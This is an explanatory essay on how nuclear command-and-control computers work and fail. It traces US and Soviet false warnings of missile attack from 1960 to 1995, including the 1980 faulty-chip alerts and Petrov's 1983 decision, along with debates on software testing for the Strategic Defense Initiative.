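# Software Faults and Hacking in Nuclear Weapons Systems as a Route to Catastrophe Without Superintelligence

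## How computers are used in controlling nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response, and orders or forbids the use of nuclear weapons. The US government calls it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Computers detect missile launches in satellite data, pass warnings to commanders, encode launch orders and guide missiles to their targets.

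Like other computers, those used in controlling nuclear weapons break down, contain mistakes and attract hackers. A nuclear war that began with a bad circuit or a stolen password would not require superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nor would it require the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control events. Whether an ordinary defect or a break-in could lead to nuclear war depends largely on where in the chain a person checks the machines and how many minutes that person has.

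### From the sensors to the president

Two US senators investigated a series of false warnings of missile attack. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives an unusually plain official description of how a warning travelled through the early-warning system, from sensors, through computer centres and communication links, to command posts.

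If Soviet submarines and silos had fired at the same moment, infrared satellites would have detected the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Coastal radars named Pave Paws would have detected the submarines' missiles within minutes, and Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars would have detected the intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. An intercontinental missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts, so the system would work at full strength only until the first of those missiles landed.

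The data went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and sent the results to the other three. A duty officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two displays of submarine launches, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD, but had only NORAD's results for anything the northern radars detected.

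Officers then conferred at up to three levels. A missile display conference linked the duty officers, who tried to work out what the sensors had detected. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

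At the lowest level, the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69, respectively. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 reached the threat assessment level. Two of them, in November 1979 and June 1980, did so because of false data that originated in the warning system's computers.

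So much sifting is needed because a detector sensitive enough to miss no launch will also react to other hot things on the ground and in the atmosphere. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, cites ground controllers of the current satellites, who counted some 8,000 infrared events a year and could assign only 200 of them to missiles. That count is probably well out of date. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, puts the number of missiles detected in a single quiet shift at six to twenty, and recent wars have produced hundreds in a day.

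The main safeguard against a mistaken sensor is the two-sensor rule, called "dual phenomenology" in US documents, under which an attack report is believed only when two physically different kinds of sensor agree. A satellite detects the heat of a burning motor, while a radar tracks a solid object in flight, so a disturbance that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other. The rule was already old when Hart and Goldwater described it, and Hayes found it still central in a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters for US nuclear forces. Newer procedures may have replaced that instruction, in which STRATCOM acknowledged that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

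Following the rule takes time. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that today's radars could confirm an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, a third of the way through its flight. A president under pressure might decide how to respond before then. The rule is also a check only on the sensors, so it gives less protection against problems in the computers that combine the two streams of data and pass on the result.

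Not every warning has to meet the same standard. Missiles aimed at troops in a region such as the Middle East have much shorter flight times, and Hayes quotes a doctrine of "assured" warning under which US commanders there accept more false reports to get warnings faster. Operators there normally have to take two separate actions to release a report, but a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis. The regional and strategic warning systems use the same satellites, so a fault in the satellites or their ground stations could affect both.

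### From the president to the launch crews

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule a lawful order. A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. In the procedure Knight-Boyle describes, the president reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to prove their identity to the command centre. The card is popularly known as "the nuclear codes", but it does not unlock anything. The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message, which could go out one minute after the president speaks. The message is reportedly only about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that unlock the weapons, and authentication codes.

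Authentication codes let the receiver tell a genuine order from a forgery. Each crew in an underground launch centre opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message. If they match, the order came through the proper channel, but the crew still doesn't know why it was given. If the president ordered a launch because of a false warning, the order would still be genuine and would pass every authentication check.

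The two-person rule applies to the next step, so no one acting alone can complete a critical action. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the two officers of a missile crew must turn their keys together, and the key switches are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot reach both. A successful turn counts as one "vote" to launch. Five crews share control of a squadron of fifty missiles, and two votes are enough. The missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, where a launch reportedly needs four people, the missiles would be ready in about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

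Engineers and officers judge all these arrangements by positive control, the assurance that the weapons will work when a proper order comes, and negative control, the assurance that nobody will use them otherwise. In a statement to the US Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) called the tension between the two the "always/never dilemma" and warned that every fix may have unintended effects elsewhere.

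The voting scheme guards against both unauthorized launches and refusals to carry out lawful orders. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from a US missile base, Wiese quotes an officer who points out that one rogue crew cannot launch by itself, while several loyal crews can override one that tries to block a lawful order. The Air Force set the threshold for launch low enough that a squadron's missiles would launch even if three of its five crews, six officers in all, refused.

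Preventing accidental launches can conflict with keeping missiles ready to launch. During maintenance, technicians fit safety pins or set manual switches that keep a missile from launching. Borja notes that the Air Force could leave these devices in place every day, which would make an accidental launch harder. But teams would then have to visit each of the scattered silos to remove them before an intentional launch, which would take minutes to hours.

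If an attack knocked out the underground launch centres, an aircraft could fire the missiles by radio. The centres normally block this by continuously sending an inhibiting signal. If the signal stops, the missiles can accept launch commands from the aircraft, because the designers had to assume that the centres might have been destroyed. A breakdown in the centres' communications would have the same effect, although a launch would still require the right commands.

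These locks and codes work well enough that Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a US weapon launching without a presidential order as extremely low. That judgement is based on public information about a secret system, and it mostly concerns accidents and disobedient crews. It does not address the more troubling case in which the locks work as intended and the president orders a launch because of bad information.

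### Launching before the warheads land

A false warning matters most when a state might act on it at once. Launch on warning means launching missiles in response to sensor reports, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Supporters argue that an attacker knows where the fixed missile silos are, and that missiles still in them when enemy warheads arrive may never be launched. They also argue that an enemy who expects retaliation within half an hour will not attack. But after subtracting the time needed for detection, briefing and transmission, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

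People disagree about how firmly the United States holds to this option. In its *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the Department of Defense told Congress that the country keeps the ability to launch during an attack but "does not depend on" doing so, and that planners had orders to reduce any pressure to do so. This was guidance from the Biden administration. It has a sound basis, because submarines at sea would probably survive an attack on US territory and could retaliate later. Critics reply that the launch system still operates on the old timetable. Former defence secretary William Perry and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, think that weapons on high alert and the threat of losing them could push a president into launching.

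According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the present arrangement argue that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack from Russia. This argument is persuasive when tensions are low, but much less so during a war or confrontation, when an attack would no longer seem absurd.

The Soviet Union appears to have solved the problem differently. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, argues that it never relied on launch on warning. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), he traces the first Soviet warning radars to the missile defence of Moscow and finds no connection with plans for a quick launch. Even after the country added satellites, geography left its leaders too little time to launch on warning. Soviet planners instead prepared to retaliate after an attack had ended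 or, from the 1980s, after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while other warheads were still in flight.

Russian officers call the latter option *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which Podvig translates as "launch under attack". The English phrase is ambiguous because US writers commonly use it for a launch while the enemy's missiles are still in the air and none has exploded. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's own book, blurred this distinction by calling the main Soviet option "launch-on-warning", a wording he later corrected after discussing it with a former Soviet defence official.

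According to the chapter, the Soviet system would have responded to a warning of attack by first issuing a "preliminary command", which connected the communication links so that a launch order could pass through them. The leader could send that order only after the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, when the sensors would have detected no attack, the leader and the defence minister would have had to tell the command post to create the signal by hand. The United States has no equivalent check on its leader. If contact with the leader failed, a command centre could launch using its own codes, but only if it had been authorised beforehand and instruments had detected nuclear explosions inside the country. A reserve channel named Perimeter could then launch rockets that broadcast the order to the silos for 20 to 50 minutes. Its designers considered a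 version that would launch those rockets automatically unless someone stopped it, but by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed that version.

If Podvig is right, a false warning alone could have brought Soviet forces to higher readiness but not set off a launch, which matters for judging the Soviet false warning of 1983. His evidence is respectable but thin. He argues from the logic of the system's design, supported by the recollections of one well-placed official. He concedes that outsiders do not know whether Russia would launch on warning today. President Putin has described a scenario that sounds like launch on warning, though the geography that ruled it out for Soviet planners has not changed.

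Much less is public about Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) finds that in almost every nuclear state a single leader has the authority to order nuclear use. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* notes that researchers infer many states' command systems from those states' broader nuclear strategies, and that some states may change their controls as a crisis deepens because they fear their weapons will fail. A country might therefore have strong negative control in peacetime but little during a crisis, when a false warning would do the most harm.

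### Faults, failures and intrusions

A fault is a defect in hardware, software or procedure. A failure is the wrong behaviour that results when the defect takes effect. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure, as when a programming error does no harm until a rare combination of inputs triggers it. An intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether to read, alter or disable it. Intruders often get in by exploiting an existing fault.

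Computer security specialists classify possible damage by its effect on data. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, which in the nuclear case include launch codes and target lists. Availability means that authorised users get prompt service when they need it. A launch centre that cannot receive an order has lost availability, which weakens positive control.

Integrity, the property most directly at stake in a false warning, means that nothing changes the data without authority, so the number of missiles on a commander's screen matches the number the sensors reported. Borja's definition covers random malfunctions as well as hackers. This suits warning computers because a duty officer can't tell from a wrong number whether a worn-out chip or a foreign intelligence service caused it.

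## False warnings of attack caused by computer faults

Between January 1979 and June 1980, US duty officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, nearly seven a day. They also held 147 conferences over possible threats, about two a week. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference.

Hart and Goldwater list the causes of those four. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. Sensors had detected real objects in both cases, but the false warnings of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 came from NORAD's computers alone.

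These figures undercount computer faults, because every routine conference followed either a real physical signal or an adjustment to a sensor. NORAD's spokesmen thought its hardware or software also sent a false message two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Those eighteen months were not unusual. In June 1978 William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, described a threat assessment conference that ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer error in a radar system. Odom noted in *Daily Report Item* that it was the third such conference that year.

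Odom was also on the line for the Mount Hebo report. The radar indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), written the same day, describes it as "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. A second radar did not confirm the track, and the predicted impact time passed. Two days later, his *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) reported that the falling-object explanation looked less probable, partly because the radar's software was supposed to recognise such objects. A year later, the senators gave that explanation without expressing doubt.

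### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and other command posts began to show a massive Soviet attack. The popular explanation, which Pentagon briefers gave reporters at the time, is that somebody had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Later histories repeat it, including Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

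The declassified record is less clear about the cause. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of government papers with commentary, NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the regular warning display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that his engineers had not managed to replicate the precise failure in the machine involved, a message generator and recorder. Hartinger (1980) left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. A rule can stop people from loading the wrong tape, but it is harder to be sure of preventing a failure that nobody can reproduce.

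The false warning came from testing on the same computers that monitored for an attack. NORAD had foreseen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but its request was turned down for lack of funds. After the false warning, the Air Force set up a separate test centre in Colorado Springs at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

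According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. At least ten fighters took off to defend against bombers. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president on board.

Accounts of what the nuclear forces did conflict. Forden writes that the crews of Minuteman missiles, the US missiles kept in silos, received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that both bombers and missiles went on full alert. But the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any nuclear force. Brown's memorandum, which accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), was written within two weeks of the event and classified top secret.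 His account deserves more weight than the later ones, although he had a department to defend. It could also be consistent with Forden's, since a warning message to missile crews is not an order to raise their alert.

Within sixty seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon could see from the sensors' direct lines that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had found nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. According to Brown, it took less than six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight, and says that the test data had been flowing for three minutes. Eight minutes would be about half the flight time of a missile fired from a submarine near the coast.

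Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole. He told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that four months later, during tests of a new Pave Paws radar, a simulated target was again mistaken for a real one. That mistake was much smaller, and duty officers dealt with it at the lowest level of conference.

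The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November warning and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote to the secretary of state that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

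### June 1980: a chip that wrote 2s

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages over them. These test messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer put the data into message form. One of its integrated circuits, which cost 46 cents, began randomly replacing zeros with 2s, so "000" could arrive as "002" or "200".

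NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no false attack. Its officers had the fullest information about what the sensors were detecting, but they could not see what NORAD was sending to everyone else. The worn-out chip was only one of the faults. The message design was also faulty even before the chip failed, because one wrong digit could turn a message into an attack report.

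On 28 May, screens at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, screens at the alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began to look for the cause. A much longer episode followed early on 3 June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs its timeline from declassified documents that sometimes conflict. The times below are in US Eastern Daylight Time.

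| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon's display shows some "non-threat" missiles, then clears within seconds |
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends its alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD gives the all clear: no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
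| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference; soon afterwards the display shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have "already impacted" |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
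| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 02:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Most of the timings come from a NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the president's command aircraft also taxied into position for take-off, but a watch officer held it there because the Pentagon's screens no longer showed submarine-launched missiles.

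The best-known telephone call about a false warning probably also came that night. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted in his memoirs what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places the call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the November warning came in the morning rather than at night, and Odom's numbers are close to the 200 and 2,020 on SAC's screens. If the call came during the threat assessment conference, NORAD had judged the data false before Brzezinski prepared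 to ring the president.

NORAD's engineers then tried to reproduce the error by running the computers in the configuration of 3 June, with a software trap added to catch it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, and the trap missed it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. Two minutes later the bomber crews were again running to their aircraft. Three and a half minutes after the first display, NORAD formally declared that there was no attack. The officers closed their conference soon afterwards, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the false report appeared. The GAO counted this as a fifth threat assessment conference, probably wrongly, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a note from the same day, places the episode below that level.

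Brown was less reassuring this time. He told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that after enough false alarms people might ignore a real one.

The chip is by far the most likely cause, since the Department of Defense traced all three incidents to the same multiplexer, but it may not explain everything. Podvig points out that random 2s cannot produce a display of six missiles, or of 9,000. Laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled out the tarnish as the cause. In July, Brown reported that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. For the second time in a year, engineers had to repair the warning system without fully knowing what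 had gone wrong.

The repairs covered the system's design as well as the chip. NORAD replaced the zero-filled attack report with a message that reported only the state of the line. It added software to check outgoing messages against the input data, and a display that showed its officers what they were transmitting. Only NORAD's commander could now release a warning message. The command posts also kept a telephone line permanently open so that one could tell another to disregard its screen.

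SAC's rules also changed. Previously, its duty officer had to alert the ground crews on any indication of attack. Under the new rules, he first had to compare NORAD's report with data coming directly from the sensors under most conditions.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet satellites that watched US missile fields followed an unusual orbit that took them high over northern Europe. From there they looked across the edge of the Earth instead of straight down, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would also have to pass through so much atmosphere that most of it would be absorbed. The designers expected this viewing angle to reduce false warnings.

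Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in a straight line when the alarm sounded. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but at that angle, which occurs near the equinox, high clouds could have reflected it like mirrors, with little air above them to absorb the light. The infrared sensor would then have registered something as bright as a missile's exhaust. As other clouds caught the sun, the computer reported four more launches.

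This reconstruction is presented as a guess, but a later Soviet change supports it. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in a different orbit over the Atlantic to view the same fields from a second angle. If the guess is right, no component broke, and the fault lay in a detection method that did not allow for a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate the satellites' warnings. Tensions were high that autumn, as the United States prepared to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov's superiors seem to have been calling him for information, so the alarm may already have reached them automatically. He had been taught that an American attack would be massive, so he judged that a warning of only five missiles was false and reported it as such. He believed that investigators later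 tried to blame him for the faults of equipment that had been rushed into service.

Petrov relied on his knowledge of strategy, not on evidence that the sensor was wrong, so the size of the error mattered. Forden suspects that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the glint had produced hundreds of reports instead of five.

Podvig worked on the same reconstruction but doubts that Petrov averted a war. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning after him, and Podvig thinks one of them would certainly have recognised it as false. He argues that even if none had, the most drastic step under Soviet plans would have been the preliminary command, not a launch. He still credits Petrov with courage. The system's designers were proud that a computer, not a person, assessed the signals, and Petrov could not know what would happen if he contradicted the computer.

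Forden and Podvig disagree mainly about Soviet doctrine. On the available evidence, Podvig's account of it is more careful, and the popular claim that one officer saved the world is probably too strong. But a doctrine describes what leaders plan to do, and no Soviet leader ever had to follow this one during a warning of hundreds of incoming missiles.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket, which climbed to nearly 930 miles, looked to Russian radar operators like a US submarine missile that would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars, plausibly as the start of a larger attack. The scientists had given notice of the launch, but apparently it never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that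 he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

Russia's sensors worked correctly. A large rocket had taken off and was climbing along roughly the path they reported. People misidentified the rocket, and no check of chips or messages would have caught that mistake.

Forden's claim that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack is hard to accept given his other evidence. Russia's satellites were monitoring the American missile fields around the clock in 1995, and he is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no attack coming from them. Yeltsin had good reason to wait because the satellites, though they could not prove that the single rocket was harmless, showed that the massive strike it was supposed to prepare the way for had not begun.

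### Whether the system worked

After the June warnings, Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. "In a real sense the total system worked properly", they wrote, because people had recognised the machines' error and prevented any irrevocable step. They also defended starting the bombers' engines, because bombers would have only a few minutes to escape an attack and the engines could easily be shut down again. Alerting crews as a precaution was established practice. Defence secretary Brown explained in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that SAC sometimes alerted its crews over routine events if these went on long enough.

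The officers had three reasons to distrust their screens on 3 June: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the numbers differed between command posts. Within minutes, all four posts concluded that the data were wrong.

Podvig accepts most of these facts but asks why the episode then lasted 33 minutes. NORAD had given the all clear in the third minute. If everyone knew the attack was false, he sees no good reason to have convened the first conference, let alone to have raised it to a higher level ten minutes later. The senators' explanation was that the Pentagon duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this "way too generous". The higher-level conference automatically set off further precautions, one of which put Pacific Command's aircraft in the air eleven minutes after NORAD had assessed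 the information as false.

He is even more critical of the response on 6 June. By then everyone knew that the system was producing false reports, yet SAC sounded the alarm again and kept it going for 13 minutes after the conference had dismissed the warning. In his view, the officers followed their checklists instead of relying on what they could see for themselves. The checklists had no step for dealing with a machine the officers did not trust, and they did not feel free to add one.

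The senators and Podvig are partly answering different questions. Hardly anyone at the command posts seems to have believed in the attack, and the senators are right that this kept the danger of a launch low. But the procedures still continued until somebody formally ended them. In peacetime, this meant some wasted fuel and lost sleep. In a confrontation, Soviet intelligence might have noticed bombers starting their engines and command aircraft taking off, and responded with precautions of its own. When reporters asked the Pentagon about this kind of chain reaction in 1980, an unnamed official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

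The confusion on 3 June raised a different worry for Hart and Goldwater, who asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had come just before it. Training officers for that possibility would be sensible, but Podvig notes that officers who have learned to suspect a trick behind every error will find errors harder to dismiss.

The errors of 1980 were also easy to recognise. A realistic pattern of missiles, as in November 1979, would have been more convincing than a scatter of 2s, and even more so if the sensors had detected something at the same moment. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the four Soviet missiles of March 1980 had led to a threat assessment conference on their own only eleven weeks before the chip failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes this argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents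 with US nuclear weapons. He adds that during a serious dispute with Moscow, nervous officers might have sent the bombers into the air, or done something worse.

Sagan took his framework from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow singled out two properties of dangerous technologies. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so quickly or rigidly that there is little room to recover from a failure. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident whatever the operators do. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Adding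 safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

The warning computers fit this description fairly well. By 1981 NORAD's system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions, and its users had only minutes to act on its warnings. In 1980, test messages meant to make the communication links more dependable falsely reported an attack because a cheap chip failed.

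A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, had reached more hopeful conclusions by studying organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability" organisations had leaders who put safety first, backups for vital parts, constant training, and a habit of letting the people on the spot make decisions. Sagan tested both theories against the nuclear record and found that Perrow's fitted it better. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a position nobody held, since the Berkeley group had described how some organisations avoid accidents for long periods and had never promised that good management could eliminate them. Other critics, such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, object that nobody has a reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, and that most disasters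 have simpler causes, such as managers who ignore warnings.

The false warnings give some support to both the high-reliability view and its critics. The high-reliability view relies mainly on backups, and a backup, the direct feed from satellites and radars, exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. But the fact that all of these warnings ended harmlessly is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if one had led to nuclear war, people would be in no position to debate it.

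The best test is probably whether the organisation learned from its failures, and Sagan thinks it learned badly. He argues that defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator and were reluctant to admit that the command system itself was poorly designed. The refusal to pay for a separate test computer until after the November warning supports his view. But no fighters took off in June 1980, and the new message format removed the flaw that had let a single wrong digit produce a false warning of attack.

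In September 1985 the GAO reported to Congress, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false events "have not stopped" and that the computers at NORAD and the other command posts still did not process data identically. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command systems, found that the failures after 1980 did not lead to alerts. The military seems to have become better at containing false warnings without learning how to prevent them.

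## Why testing cannot rule out dangerous software faults

When a chip wears out, as NORAD's apparently did in June 1980, an engineer can replace it. Software does not wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, points out that software faults are present from the first day. Failures seem random only because inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, and one of them eventually triggers the fault. A spare computer running the same program does not protect against this, because it has the same fault and will fail on the same input.

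Software is also harder to test than most machines. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so an engineer who has tried a few loads can be confident about the loads in between. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains that programs don't behave this predictably. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and one changed digit can send it down a path nobody has tried. Programs also lack the repetition that makes computer chips testable despite their many states. Manufacturers build chips from many copies of small circuits, each of which they can test completely.

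Some of the worst faults are in the specification, the written statement of what the program should do. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes an early example. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising Moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should respond.

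The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 probably had a similar cause. No data came back from the descent, but NASA's investigators inferred that the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, high above the surface, and that the touchdown sensors registered the jolt as contact with the ground. The software would then have stored the signal and shut off the engines when it began checking for touchdown, about 40 metres up. Engineers knew the sensors could produce such a signal, but the software's requirements did not mention it. If the investigators were right, the program did roughly what its specification called for, and a test based on that specification would have found nothing wrong.

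### The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored how to shoot down Soviet missiles from orbit and from the ground. The defence system's software would have had to detect launches, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check for hits. One official study estimated that it would need 6 to 10 million lines of code.

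David Parnas resigned from the programme's advisory panel on computing in June 1985. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 aircraft and was still a Navy consultant, so he was not opposed to weapons research.

Parnas's argument starts from the trial and error that makes software reliable in practice. Programmers write a program without expecting it to be right, run it, and fix what goes wrong. Managers release it when new errors turn up slowly enough to be acceptable, and programmers keep fixing it in the field. Parnas describes programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

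SDI would have had almost none of these opportunities. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. The attack might also destroy an unpredictable combination of the system's computers. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, which is a weaker claim than saying it would fail.

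The rest of the panel disagreed. Its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), accepted that no full-scale test was possible short of war, and criticised contractors for designing the weapons first and leaving the software to be added later. But America's own nuclear missiles could not be tested at full scale either, and people trusted them because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can estimate how a large number would perform. The panel therefore proposed battle stations that depended little on one another, so that tests of a few would show how the whole system would perform. It estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent in some cases.

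This is the best reply Parnas received, and following it would have made the software easier to write and test, but it is less convincing about the system as a whole. Borning objects that each station would still need to do the complete job, and that stations would still affect one another, for example when debris from one station's target confused another's sensors. Stations running the same program would also share its faults, so their failures would not be independent, unlike those of missiles with separate mechanical defects.

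John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, went further in a draft letter, accusing the critics of speaking beyond their competence (McCarthy, 1985). He wrote that AT&T had switched on a program of 50 million lines and that it "worked well from the moment it was put into operation", although nobody had tested it in "battle". He thought mathematical proofs and simulated attacks, some harsher than a real one, could make SDI's software reliable too.

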